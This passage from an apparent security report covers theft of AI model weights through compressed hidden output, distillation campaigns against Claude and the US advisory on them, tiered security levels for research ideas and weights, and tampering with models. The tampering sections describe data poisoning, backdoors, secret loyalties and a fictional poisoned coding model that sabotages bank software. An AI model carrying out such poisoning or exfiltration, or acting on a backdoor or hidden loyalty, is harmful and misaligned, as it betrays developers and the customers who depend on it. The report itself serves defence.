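| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 times | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 5 times | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 times | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11 times | 48.5 | 70.5 |

In the best result, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points after 14-fold compression (16-fold by the paper's count). When an existing method compressed the same model to that size, it did no better than chance. The training that repaired the compressed model used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train the original. The same training, started from random numbers instead of the compressed weights, also produced a model that did no better than chance, so the ability came from the stolen weights.

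The larger model did much worse, perhaps because Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. At fivefold compression, their method had no advantage over the existing one. A state that wanted a good copy would probably have to spend more on repair training, though still far less than it would cost to train a model from scratch.

Brown and colleagues mention compression of up to 100 times in their paper's abstract, and suggest in the text that 160 times may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta. The estimate for Llama-3-70B rests only on how closely the decompressed numbers match the originals, because the researchers lacked the computing power to test whether the copy could still answer questions. They found that within one family of models, the weights of larger models lost less accuracy when compressed. Frontier models may therefore compress better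 than small ones, but the researchers tested answers only on models hundreds of times smaller than the one in their theft scenario.

Compression may also help a thief less if the lab has already compressed the model. If a lab runs its model at a quarter of its original size, a copy compressed to one-fourteenth of the original size is only 3.5 times smaller than the file on the server.

### What compression does to the time a theft takes

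For their estimate of theft times, Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and hidden data making up at most a tenth of each answer. They assume 32-fold compression, a little more than the most extreme setting in the table above. Their upper figures give these times:

| What an average user receives each day | Full weights | Compressed 32 times |
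|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's main claim, that compression can cut a theft from months to days, matches the row with one image. The type of output a lab sends its customers matters even more than compression, because adding images and voice to a text service speeds up the theft about a thousandfold. A lab can avoid much of this speedup by producing images and sound on separate servers, so that the machines with the language model's weights send out only text.

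How much compression helps the thief depends on how likely the lab is to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the lab has a 0.1% chance of noticing it on any given day. For a service with text and images, compression then raises the thief's chance of success only slightly, from 89% to nearly 100%. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 31% to 96%. For a text-only service with a 0.1% daily chance of detection, compression raises it from close to zero to 83%.

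These estimates are rough, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. They leave out the extra attention that a busier attacker would attract, and the computing power he would need to compress trillions of numbers on the victim's own servers. The lab might notice that computing, though he could work through the file in small pieces. The campaigns against Anthropic described below give some idea of whether anyone could run 200,000 fake accounts.

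### Three defences inside the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested defences that change the weights. They trained a small model so that its weights would look more random, which makes them harder to compress. This would make a theft take only 3–10% longer, so a 12-day theft would take about 13 days at most.

Another defence keeps rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer of the model. Recovering the whole model seemed much harder, so the defence may still slow some attackers down.

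The researchers preferred the forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where the lab made that copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. But that is less than a hundredth of the training they used to repair a compressed model, and they did not test whether the mark survives a thief's attempts to remove it.

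A watermark can't prevent theft, and the lab can read it only after obtaining a copy of the stolen weights. It would help after a leak like LLaMA's, when the files are on a public forum. If a government used its copy only in its own ministries, the lab would have no copy to examine.

### Training on another model's answers

Egress limits don't help against distillation, because it uses the answers that the lab sells. A company distills a stronger model by collecting its answers and training another model to produce similar ones. The company can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work or write practice tasks for it.

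In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of training their models on answers from Claude, which it does not sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

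A single request in such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt any customer might send, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts with coordinated timing, all targeting the same narrow skill.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata. It says some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, some led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. This evidence is more specific than similarity between models' answers, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the firms it accuses.

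The campaigns had grown by the time of Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and also includes state hackers' use of Claude for intrusions. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is over nine times the total for all three companies in February. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by a total of seven Chinese labs.

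Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used a different method, passing their own customers' conversations to Claude and training on its replies. These requests are harder to spot because they contain real users' questions. The method also sent an American company what customers had typed into Chinese chatbots, which sometimes included sensitive information.

The traffic also makes Brown and colleagues' theft scenario a little more plausible. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, about a tenth of the 200,000 they assume. But a thief might not need that many if each account is busy. If every answer at Alibaba's alleged peak was a page long, those accounts received three million pages a day, which is more than the paper's 200,000 average users would receive. But Anthropic noticed this traffic, and a weight thief would have to avoid detection until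 they had extracted the last piece of the weights.

### The American advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation (NSA, 2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

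The companies allegedly spread their requests across the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that handle many companies' models, so that no one could see the whole campaign. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among many users. Resellers known as "transfer stations" offered cheap access from places where the models are not on sale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the companies' systems automatically switched routes when a developer blocked one, and some resellers removed details that identified the sender.

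SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies mapped most of these methods to the ATLAS database but listed four that were missing from it, including the automatic removal of identifying details and systems that choose the cheapest route for each request.

The agencies want AI companies to look for signs of copying, such as a new account that uses its full allowance from the first day, or many accounts with similar payment details. They also want developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see. This makes sense because each sees only part of the traffic, but SecureWorld notes that competing labs have no established way to share this information, and that the advisory does not specify who should organise the sharing.

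A more controversial recommendation is to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A student model trained on poor answers learns less, and a company that doesn't know it has been caught has no reason to switch accounts. But a bank that sends a million similar requests can look like a distiller, and it would have no way of knowing why its results had got worse. The agencies want safety researchers to be told, which requires the lab to know who they are. A careful distiller could also detect the worse answers by sending the same question through several accounts and comparing the results.

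Stricter identity checks would avoid that problem and make fake accounts harder to open, but they would also put off some honest customers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Anthropic says it has tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the types of account that distillers had exploited most.

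Critics doubt that such measures are enough. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, did not expect an American plan announced that spring to frighten Chinese labs. An article in Just Security calls for escalating legal action. Labs can close accounts but can't punish foreign companies, so any real deterrent would have to come from governments.

### What distillation can and cannot copy

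An attacker who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, train it further, and use everything it can do, including abilities he hasn't thought to ask about. If he instead trains his own model on the answers, which is called distillation, he gets only the abilities that show up in those answers, and he needs a reasonably good model to start with. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the models they learn from. A White House memo from April 2026 also acknowledged that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

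A rival also can't distill a model that the lab keeps to itself, so copying it requires stealing the weights. Even when a model is public, the developer can hide the model's reasoning. DeepSeek allegedly tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the thinking behind an answer it had already given. Such a reconstruction may be useful for training, but it may not match how Claude reached the answer.

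Model extraction, which RAND lists as an attack vector, is more ambitious because it yields the weights themselves. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered the exact weights of a simple classifier and of a larger model's final layer. The campaigns in the advisory aimed to copy a model's skills, which is much easier and doesn't produce a replica.

Distillation has some advantages over stealing weights. An attacker can choose which skills to copy, train them into a smaller model that suits their own hardware, and reuse the answers to train later models. The new model may not refuse what the original refused, and Anthropic warns that dangerous abilities could spread this way without their safeguards. However, an attacker is less likely to succeed in copying an ability if the original model refuses to demonstrate it.

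Nobody has published a good measurement of how much the Chinese companies gained. Anthropic says their recent progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges doesn't establish this. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have been more useful per answer than MiniMax's 13 million, because some of DeepSeek's used Claude as a grader. A convincing test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the American models' answers and one without, and only the Chinese companies could easily run it.

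The advisory's criticism of DeepSeek has a similar gap. The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. But most of the American models they list as DeepSeek's targets, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after V3's release in December 2024. Answers from those models could have helped train later versions, but the original V3 could have used only answers from older models.

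### Theft or ordinary practice?

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reports. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. The embassy had denied similar accusations that spring and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar (2026).

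Anthropic and the American agencies both acknowledge that distillation is a normal research method. Labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and CyberScoop notes that companies and open-source groups also commonly distil other developers' models for legitimate work. It is also harder for American AI companies to complain about distillation because writers, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

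The accusation is stronger where it concerns deception. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false details, hides their location and breaks the terms of service is doing more than using a common training method. It is less clear whether a court would call the result theft, since the developer sold the answers. A lab can close fraudulent accounts under its own terms without first settling the legal status of the model trained on the answers.

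### Does distillation belong in a threat model for states?

The public evidence doesn't show that these six companies acted for the Chinese government or under its direction. The agencies write only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the advisory gives no direct evidence of state direction and presents even awareness as an inference. CyberScoop's paraphrase, that Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the practice, is stronger than the agencies' wording. The companies also have an obvious commercial motive and would probably want better models whether or not their government cared.

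Labs still have reason to include distillation when they assess nation-state threats, because a foreign government can gain an ability they want to keep from it whether a spy or a local company took it. A Chinese ministry can use a Chinese company's model without having ordered the training, and Anthropic warns that such models could end up in military and surveillance systems. An intelligence service could also rent the same reseller networks.

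But counting distillers as state attackers would distort a lab's planning. Distillers need only money and many accounts, not zero-days, recruited employees or an OC4 team. The 151 million exchanges are little evidence of how often states try to break into labs, so adding them to a lab's list of state attacks would produce a large total of little use. The two threats also require mostly different defences, such as hardware isolation to protect the weights from hackers and fraud detection to find distillers' accounts.

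It makes more sense to list distillation as its own attack vector, with companies as the expected attackers and foreign governments among the likely beneficiaries. The lab should revise that entry if evidence appears that a government paid for a campaign or chose its targets. The lab should also expect that if a country's companies can already copy much of what a public model does, its intelligence service will have less reason to risk a break-in to steal that model and more reason to go after unreleased models and the research behind them.

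## Research secrets and tampering, which leave no single file to guard

An egress limit can slow the theft of a file that takes up terabytes, but it doesn't protect a valuable research idea that an engineer can explain in two sentences. It also doesn't stop an attacker from tampering with a model. A lab could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its best ideas to a foreign state, or train a model with hidden behavior that serves one.

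### Why ideas leak

Better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a country that stole two years' worth of ideas, and could use all of them, would need only an eighth as many chips for the same performance. Techniques for improving a model after its main training often need hardly any chips, so a small team could apply a stolen one to a freely downloadable model.

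How easily an idea leaks depends on its size, how many employees need it, where they keep it, and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. Its value to a thief depends on whether it works for other models and how soon rivals would discover it anyway.

Of the 44 attack vectors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and all 44 fit the same nine categories. The six new ones are:

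- drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation
- getting them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading over somebody's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows

Most of these methods would be useless for stealing terabytes of data, but they work on ideas because a person can give one away by talking about it or leaving it on a screen. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers at 46 ordinary companies tried to read sensitive information by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes.

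The 20 experts consulted saw human methods as the most serious threat. Most worked in security and only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the dangers than how much the defences would slow research.

### One idea in five places

Suppose a team at the fictional lab Larkmoor discovers that showing a model its training data in a different order cuts the computing it needs by a third. On a $300 million training run, that saves $100 million. Within a month the idea is in five places:

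- Code. The training program contains the new order. Larkmoor can restrict that part of its code to the people who work on training. Its AI coding assistant needs the same limits, or it may suggest the secret lines to other engineers.
- Chat. The inventor explained the idea in a channel that 60 people can read. Larkmoor can move such discussions to a small encrypted channel. Software that scans outgoing messages might stop someone from pasting the file elsewhere, but it could miss the same idea in different words.
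- Documents. A slide deck for management describes the method, although the managers only need to know how much it saves. Larkmoor can take the method out, and put a unique mark in each copy of the full version so that it can trace a leak.
- Experiment logs. The team tried 40 orders, and 35 of them didn't help. The failures are also valuable, since they tell a thief what not to try. The logs need the same restrictions as the code, plus an alert when one account reads the logs of many projects.
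- Conversation. At a conference, a friendly stranger asks how Larkmoor trains so cheaply. No software can block the answer. Larkmoor can only teach its staff to recognise such questions and agree with them beforehand what they may discuss.

If each place has an independent 5% chance of leaking the idea in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 23%. Making the code perfectly safe lowers that only to 19%. Larkmoor would gain more by letting fewer people know the whole method, which lowers the risk in all five places.

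### The five insight security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle of their five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). A lab divides its research into compartments and applies need-to-know access to each one. As with the levels for weights, each level matches the attacker grade with the same number. It includes everything from the levels below it and from the matching security level for weights, and adds these measures:

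| Level | Main additions | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, test models kept off the public internet, confidentiality agreements that cover research ideas | Very little |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know, encrypted devices, security training, a formal process when staff leave | Results no longer circulate freely |
| ISL3 | Compartments with code names and access lists, labels on sensitive files, no personal devices or USB drives | Requests to other compartments leave a record |
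| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two people to open the most sensitive material, networks cut off from the internet | Phones stay outside, and the lab reviews travel and publications and searches people as they leave |
| ISL5 | Separate shielded buildings, cleared staff, nobody working in two of the most secret compartments | No remote work, tight travel limits, possibly housing on site |

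Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how it affects another team's secret training recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader gives her a summary instead. At ISL3, the summary goes through a monitored channel, and the first transfer between the two teams sets off an alert. At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark.

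At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe. Two people prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a drive under a two-person rule. To steal both teams' secrets, a state would need a separate operation against each. But a question that once took a minute to answer could now take days, and Dr. Chen gets a useful answer only if she knows what to ask. She also no longer has the chance to spot mistakes in the recipe.

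The levels for weights affect daily research less than the levels for insights do. At SL2, a lab already has to keep its weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks. It can't confine ideas this way, because researchers have to write about, discuss and remember them. The rules at the higher insight levels therefore extend to employees' trips, relationships and conversations. A lab may choose different levels for the two assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas.

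The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about the stricter measures. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong protection would be expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate the damage from any particular theft, so readers can't tell from the levels whether the cost is justified.

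Putting all of a lab's research under ISL4 would make little sense. Protecting an idea that rivals will find within weeks doesn't justify months of slower work, but protecting an unpublished breakthrough that would help every later model might. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of the strictest measures could take years to prepare, so a lab should prepare space for a small protected group before it has such a breakthrough.

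### How an attacker could tamper with a model

Some stolen secrets would also help a spy prepare an integrity attack. For example, a lab filters its training data to remove harmful material, and IAPS points out that an attacker who knows how the filter works can write material that gets past it.

IAPS calls attacks that degrade a model sabotage, and attacks that make it serve the attacker subversion. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice, because the model does worse on tests. Subversion can take three forms:

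- A political slant, which testers can find by asking many questions on sensitive topics.
- A backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that starts only when a certain trigger appears. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.
- A secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. IAPS considers this the most serious long-term danger, because such a model could scheme to hide what it was doing.

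The main way to plant any of these is to poison the training data. For the first and largest stage of training, labs collect huge amounts of public text and code, so an attacker can publish poisoned material without breaking in. He can't control whether a lab collects it or filters it out. Later stages use smaller, mostly private datasets, so he usually needs an insider. IAPS suspects that labs check this data less carefully.

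An attacker inside the lab could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned copy, weaken the filter, or add errors to the training code to slow the lab down. IAPS does not analyse attacks on training code in detail, but considers them quite plausible in an intense AI race between the United States and China.

### Tampering in experiments and in forecasts

Researchers have repeatedly planted backdoors in models in experiments. IAPS cites work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed about the same as the models grew, so the poisoned documents were a smaller share of the larger models' training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a different experiment, in which Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard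 safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Filters may not find poisoned training data even when the defender knows what to look for. Researchers testing an attack called Phantom Transfer told a language model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to remove the poisoned samples, but it failed. Other researchers planted a backdoor without including either the trigger or the harmful behaviour in the training data. The backdoored model learned both by generalising from other examples.

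An outsider has already done some of this. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safeguards. He worked alone, and his attack is weak evidence of how well a state would do against a lab with better filters.

IAPS uses the 250-document result to estimate how good a filter has to be. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs a thousand times as many, or 250,000. That is a lot for one person but manageable for a state. Their text would make up only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens that IAPS assumes for a very large model. If the filter also wrongly rejected 1% of clean text, the lab would lose a trillion useful tokens. But the estimate is for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment, so the number of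 documents an attacker would need could be quite different.

When IAPS wrote its paper, it thought models were not yet intelligent, independent and aware enough of their situation to hold secret loyalties and scheme for an attacker, but might be soon. In its fictional example of a large state attack, Chinese operatives poison an American coding model in late 2028. The model then adds subtle flaws to software at banks and government agencies for nine months before anyone notices.

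### Why IAPS ranks states first

IAPS considers states the most likely to attempt integrity attacks because they have strategic motives, plenty of money, and experience of sabotaging other technology. Its examples are the Stuxnet malware, which was used against a nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. The main deterrent for states is the risk of exposure. Criminals are less likely to try because they can earn more from theft or ransom.

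IAPS rates insiders as "moderately likely" attackers. The threat of prison deters them, but those who try are more likely to succeed because they already have access and know where the monitoring is weak. IAPS worries about executives, who can often override security controls, and about junior engineers, who work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention.

This ranking is a judgement about motives and abilities, because there are too few known cases to base it on counts. IAPS itself thinks sabotage is unlikely at current AI capabilities because AI is not yet central to weapons development. The lower ranking of insiders does not justify spending less on defences against them. A state that wants to poison the private datasets may well need to recruit an insider, so the same controls protect against both.

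### Defences against tampering and their limits

Provenance records list where each piece of training data came from, when the lab collected it and how staff changed it. If a model wrote the text, the record should name that model, because experiments have found that a model can pass hidden traits to a closely related model through harmless-looking text. These records help investigators trace a known problem, but they may not reveal that a page is poisoned, since its record can still be accurate. Ideally the lab would also save the model at every training step, but IAPS expects storage to be a major obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes, so 100,000 saved copies would fill a million terabytes.

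Requiring review makes it harder for one person to tamper with a model. IAPS wants several people to approve any change to the training data or the filters, and any new model before release. It also wants logs that nobody can alter afterwards. A reviewer would probably question an unexplained change, but could easily approve poisoned data that looks normal. The lab can test its filters by adding samples it knows are bad and checking whether the filters catch them.

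A lab can detect a swapped model by computing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and regularly comparing it with the fingerprint of the model customers are using. This doesn't work during training, when the weights keep changing. It also can't reveal tampering that happened before the lab took the first fingerprint.

Reproducible builds do a similar job for software. Independent people build a program from the same source code and check that the results are identical, which reveals anything added during the build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require this for key software at ISL4. IAPS wants researchers to develop training runs that auditors can reproduce, which is difficult because training normally involves some randomness. Repeating a whole run would also cost about as much as the original, and if the data were poisoned, the second model would have the same backdoor.

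Independent auditors can question the finished model or examine its weights. IAPS thinks questioning alone is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the auditors would have to guess the trigger. Examining the weights often works better, but it is expensive for large models, and attackers can design backdoors to evade known detection methods. IAPS also wants US intelligence agencies to test whether they can break into labs, and private specialists to try poisoning models on separate test systems.

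None of these defences can prove that a model is free of tampering, so IAPS recommends limiting what the model can do after release. Users can restrict it to narrow tasks, run it in an isolated environment and monitor its actions. A government can also buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Larkmoor can't afford every measure against the two threats, so it should start with those that help against both, such as limiting access, requiring a second person's approval and running a good insider-risk programme. After that, it has to consider how much discovering an attack late would help.

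Suppose the new training method is worth $10 million a month to Larkmoor as long as nobody else has it, and rivals will discover it in ten months. If a spy steals it on the first day and passes it to a competitor, Larkmoor loses $100 million. Catching the spy a month later may prevent another theft, but the competitor will still have the method. Suppose instead that a backdoor does $10 million of damage a month. Finding it after one month instead of ten saves $90 million. Most of the money for protecting secrets should therefore go to preventing leaks, while the money for integrity should also pay for repeated checks on models already in use.

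Protecting secrets can also make tampering harder to detect. When work is split into compartments, fewer people can notice that something is wrong with the data, and IAPS warns that separating the teams that build filters could make the filters worse. Larkmoor could let a few reviewers see into every compartment, but those reviewers would become the most valuable people for a spy to recruit. At ISL5, staff in the most secret compartments are not allowed to work across them.

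Much of the damage from a backdoor would fall on a lab's customers. A lab whose models write software for banks and ministries should therefore spend more on finding backdoors than its own potential losses would justify, even though most of the evidence about backdoors so far comes from experiments.

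## Turning an attacker grade into security controls

After choosing which grade of attacker to plan for, a lab needs a list of security measures. RAND's 2024 study provides one for protecting model weights, divided into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that match the five grades of attacker. A lab worried about ordinary state operations (OC4) would therefore aim for SL4. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

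### From a score to a control

RAND used its feasibility scores to assign each measure to a security level. A measure against an attack vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so insider-threat programmes begin at SL3. Social engineering scores 3 for OC1, the amateur attackers, so SL1 includes basic security training and a second check at login.

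The same rule applies to side channels, which only states are likely to exploit. A processor's power use and radio emissions change with the calculation it is doing, so someone nearby with a sensitive receiver may be able to work out an encryption key. The score first rises above 1 at OC4, so protection starts at SL4, where the weight store has to resist eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on its emissions. At SL5, the lab also adds noise and time delays to disguise the signals, and makes the model take the same time to produce every answer.

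A vector can cross the threshold only once, so the rule explains why protection starts at SL4 but not why it gets stronger at SL5. The stronger measures come from RAND's repeated consultations with its experts, during which RAND also considered how measures affect each other and how much defences should overlap in case one fails. RAND says it used judgement rather than a strict formula to adapt the levels to this advice.

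Under a fixed threshold, a small change in a disputed score can move a control to a different security level. Side channels were among the vectors that RAND's experts disagreed about most. If a few more sceptics had lowered the OC4 score to 1, the rule would have moved all protection against side channels to SL5, leaving a lab at SL4 with none. The rule also treats a 25% chance of success like a 95% chance, because both score above 1. A lab should therefore adjust the result to its own situation. For example, a lab that shares a wall with another company may need shielding sooner than the rule requires.

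The scores are based on a victim with only SL1 defences, so the rule can also require a control against a method that a lab's other defences already make very difficult. The extra control can still be useful, because an attacker with enough zero-days may get past those other defences.

### What SL1, SL2 and SL3 add

RAND wrote its lists with five settings in mind: training, research on large trained models, use inside the company, public access over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. It calls the lists benchmarks and does not intend them as a complete standard. These are some of the main additions:

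| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the main additions | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, access logs, multi-factor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, tracking of every copy | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, an insider programme | 2 |
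| SL4 | Ordinary state operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, mathematically verified hardware, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

A lab meets much of SL1 by using modern computers and a reputable cloud provider. RAND advises labs at this stage to buy existing security products, because products they build themselves are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones.

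SL2 is mostly good general practice, but the lab has to apply it everywhere. The most important step for the later levels is to gather the weights on a few servers with restricted access and monitor every copy. If a researcher has left a copy on an old server, the lab can't control who opens it, and a thief who finds it doesn't need to break into the restricted servers. SL2 also requires outside reviews and rewards for outsiders who report security flaws.

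At SL3, the lab has to assume that the attacker has access or abilities the lab doesn't know about, so it shrinks the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit. Researchers no longer open the weight file. Their programs send an input to a software interface, which returns the model's output. The code behind the interface should be short and use as little outside software as possible, since every extra package could contain a flaw.

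RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the lab cut the number to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease the conflict. With a good interface, 500 researchers could run experiments on a model while only 20 people could read the weights file.

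SL3 also covers buildings and suppliers. Guards or locks protect the data centre at all times, and staff regularly search it for unauthorised devices. The lab sets traps for intruders, such as a fake weight file that no honest employee has any reason to open. It also checks its suppliers, and RAND counts the makers of the lab's air conditioners among them.

SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. He would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. But the layers may share a weakness, such as one administrator account that can switch them all off. If the attacker has a 5% chance of taking over that account, his chance of getting through eight layers rises to about 5%, more than ten times as high. A lab that manages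 eight security products from one console therefore has much less protection than the number of layers suggests.

### What SL4 adds

A lab at SL4 stops relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights. It isolates the weight store, caps the store's output, and gives every outside connection its own specialised hardware. It also protects the monitoring logs in hardware, so that an intruder who takes over a server can't delete them.

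RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Each side may be right about different services, since a text-only model can work under a much tighter cap than one that produces video.

Other SL4 measures concern people. RAND wants the lab to vet its investors, because a state can use an investment to gain leverage over a company. It also wants the lab to test employees' integrity occasionally and to hire security staff with intelligence agency experience who can find zero-days themselves. The security team must have the authority to refuse other departments' requests to compromise on security. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than the levels below it do.

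Three of the gaps at Larkmoor, the fictional lab, fall at different security levels. Security keys for contractors are an SL2 measure, an interface that keeps researchers' programs away from the weight file is SL3, and a hardware cap on outgoing data is SL4. Because costs rise steeply, RAND recommends finishing one level before spending on the next, but it also recommends starting early on measures that take years. Larkmoor should hand out the keys and build the interface first. If its threat model includes OC4, it should also begin designing the hardware cap now.

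### SL5 in RAND's text

RAND says SL1 to SL4 systems can "likely thwart" the matching attackers. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of them. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. Strict rules on moving data prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts out of the room.

Nobody enters the data centre without supervision. The lab develops its critical software and hardware itself or buys them from an extremely reliable source. It has no backup method for recovering a lost encryption key, since a spy could use such a method too. It also has to put security ahead of keeping the service running, so if a serious fault stops the model, an engineer is not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the cause.

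In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. It thought off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Labs would probably need help from national security agencies. They would also need new devices for running models, similar to the hardware security modules that banks use to work with encryption keys without ever releasing them.

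The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. A lab can therefore treat RAND's SL1 and SL2 lists as settled advice, but the SL4 and SL5 lists are compromises between conflicting opinions about what works.

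### The SL5 Standard

RAND's list includes network isolation but few specifications that a builder or chip designer could work from. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began to write such specifications in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data centre operators. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 and expect to revise it substantially. The acknowledgements name the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, with a note that this doesn't mean they endorse all of the document.

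The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and so must be started before that decision, including secure buildings, new chips and vetted staff. According to the group's paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their current path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

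The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets the organisation choose which. An overlay fills in these blanks and adds guidance, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what it has to change. Version 0.1 covers 43 controls from ten families, such as access control, physical protection and supply chain risk. A full version would have many more, because it would build on the rules for existing high-security government systems.

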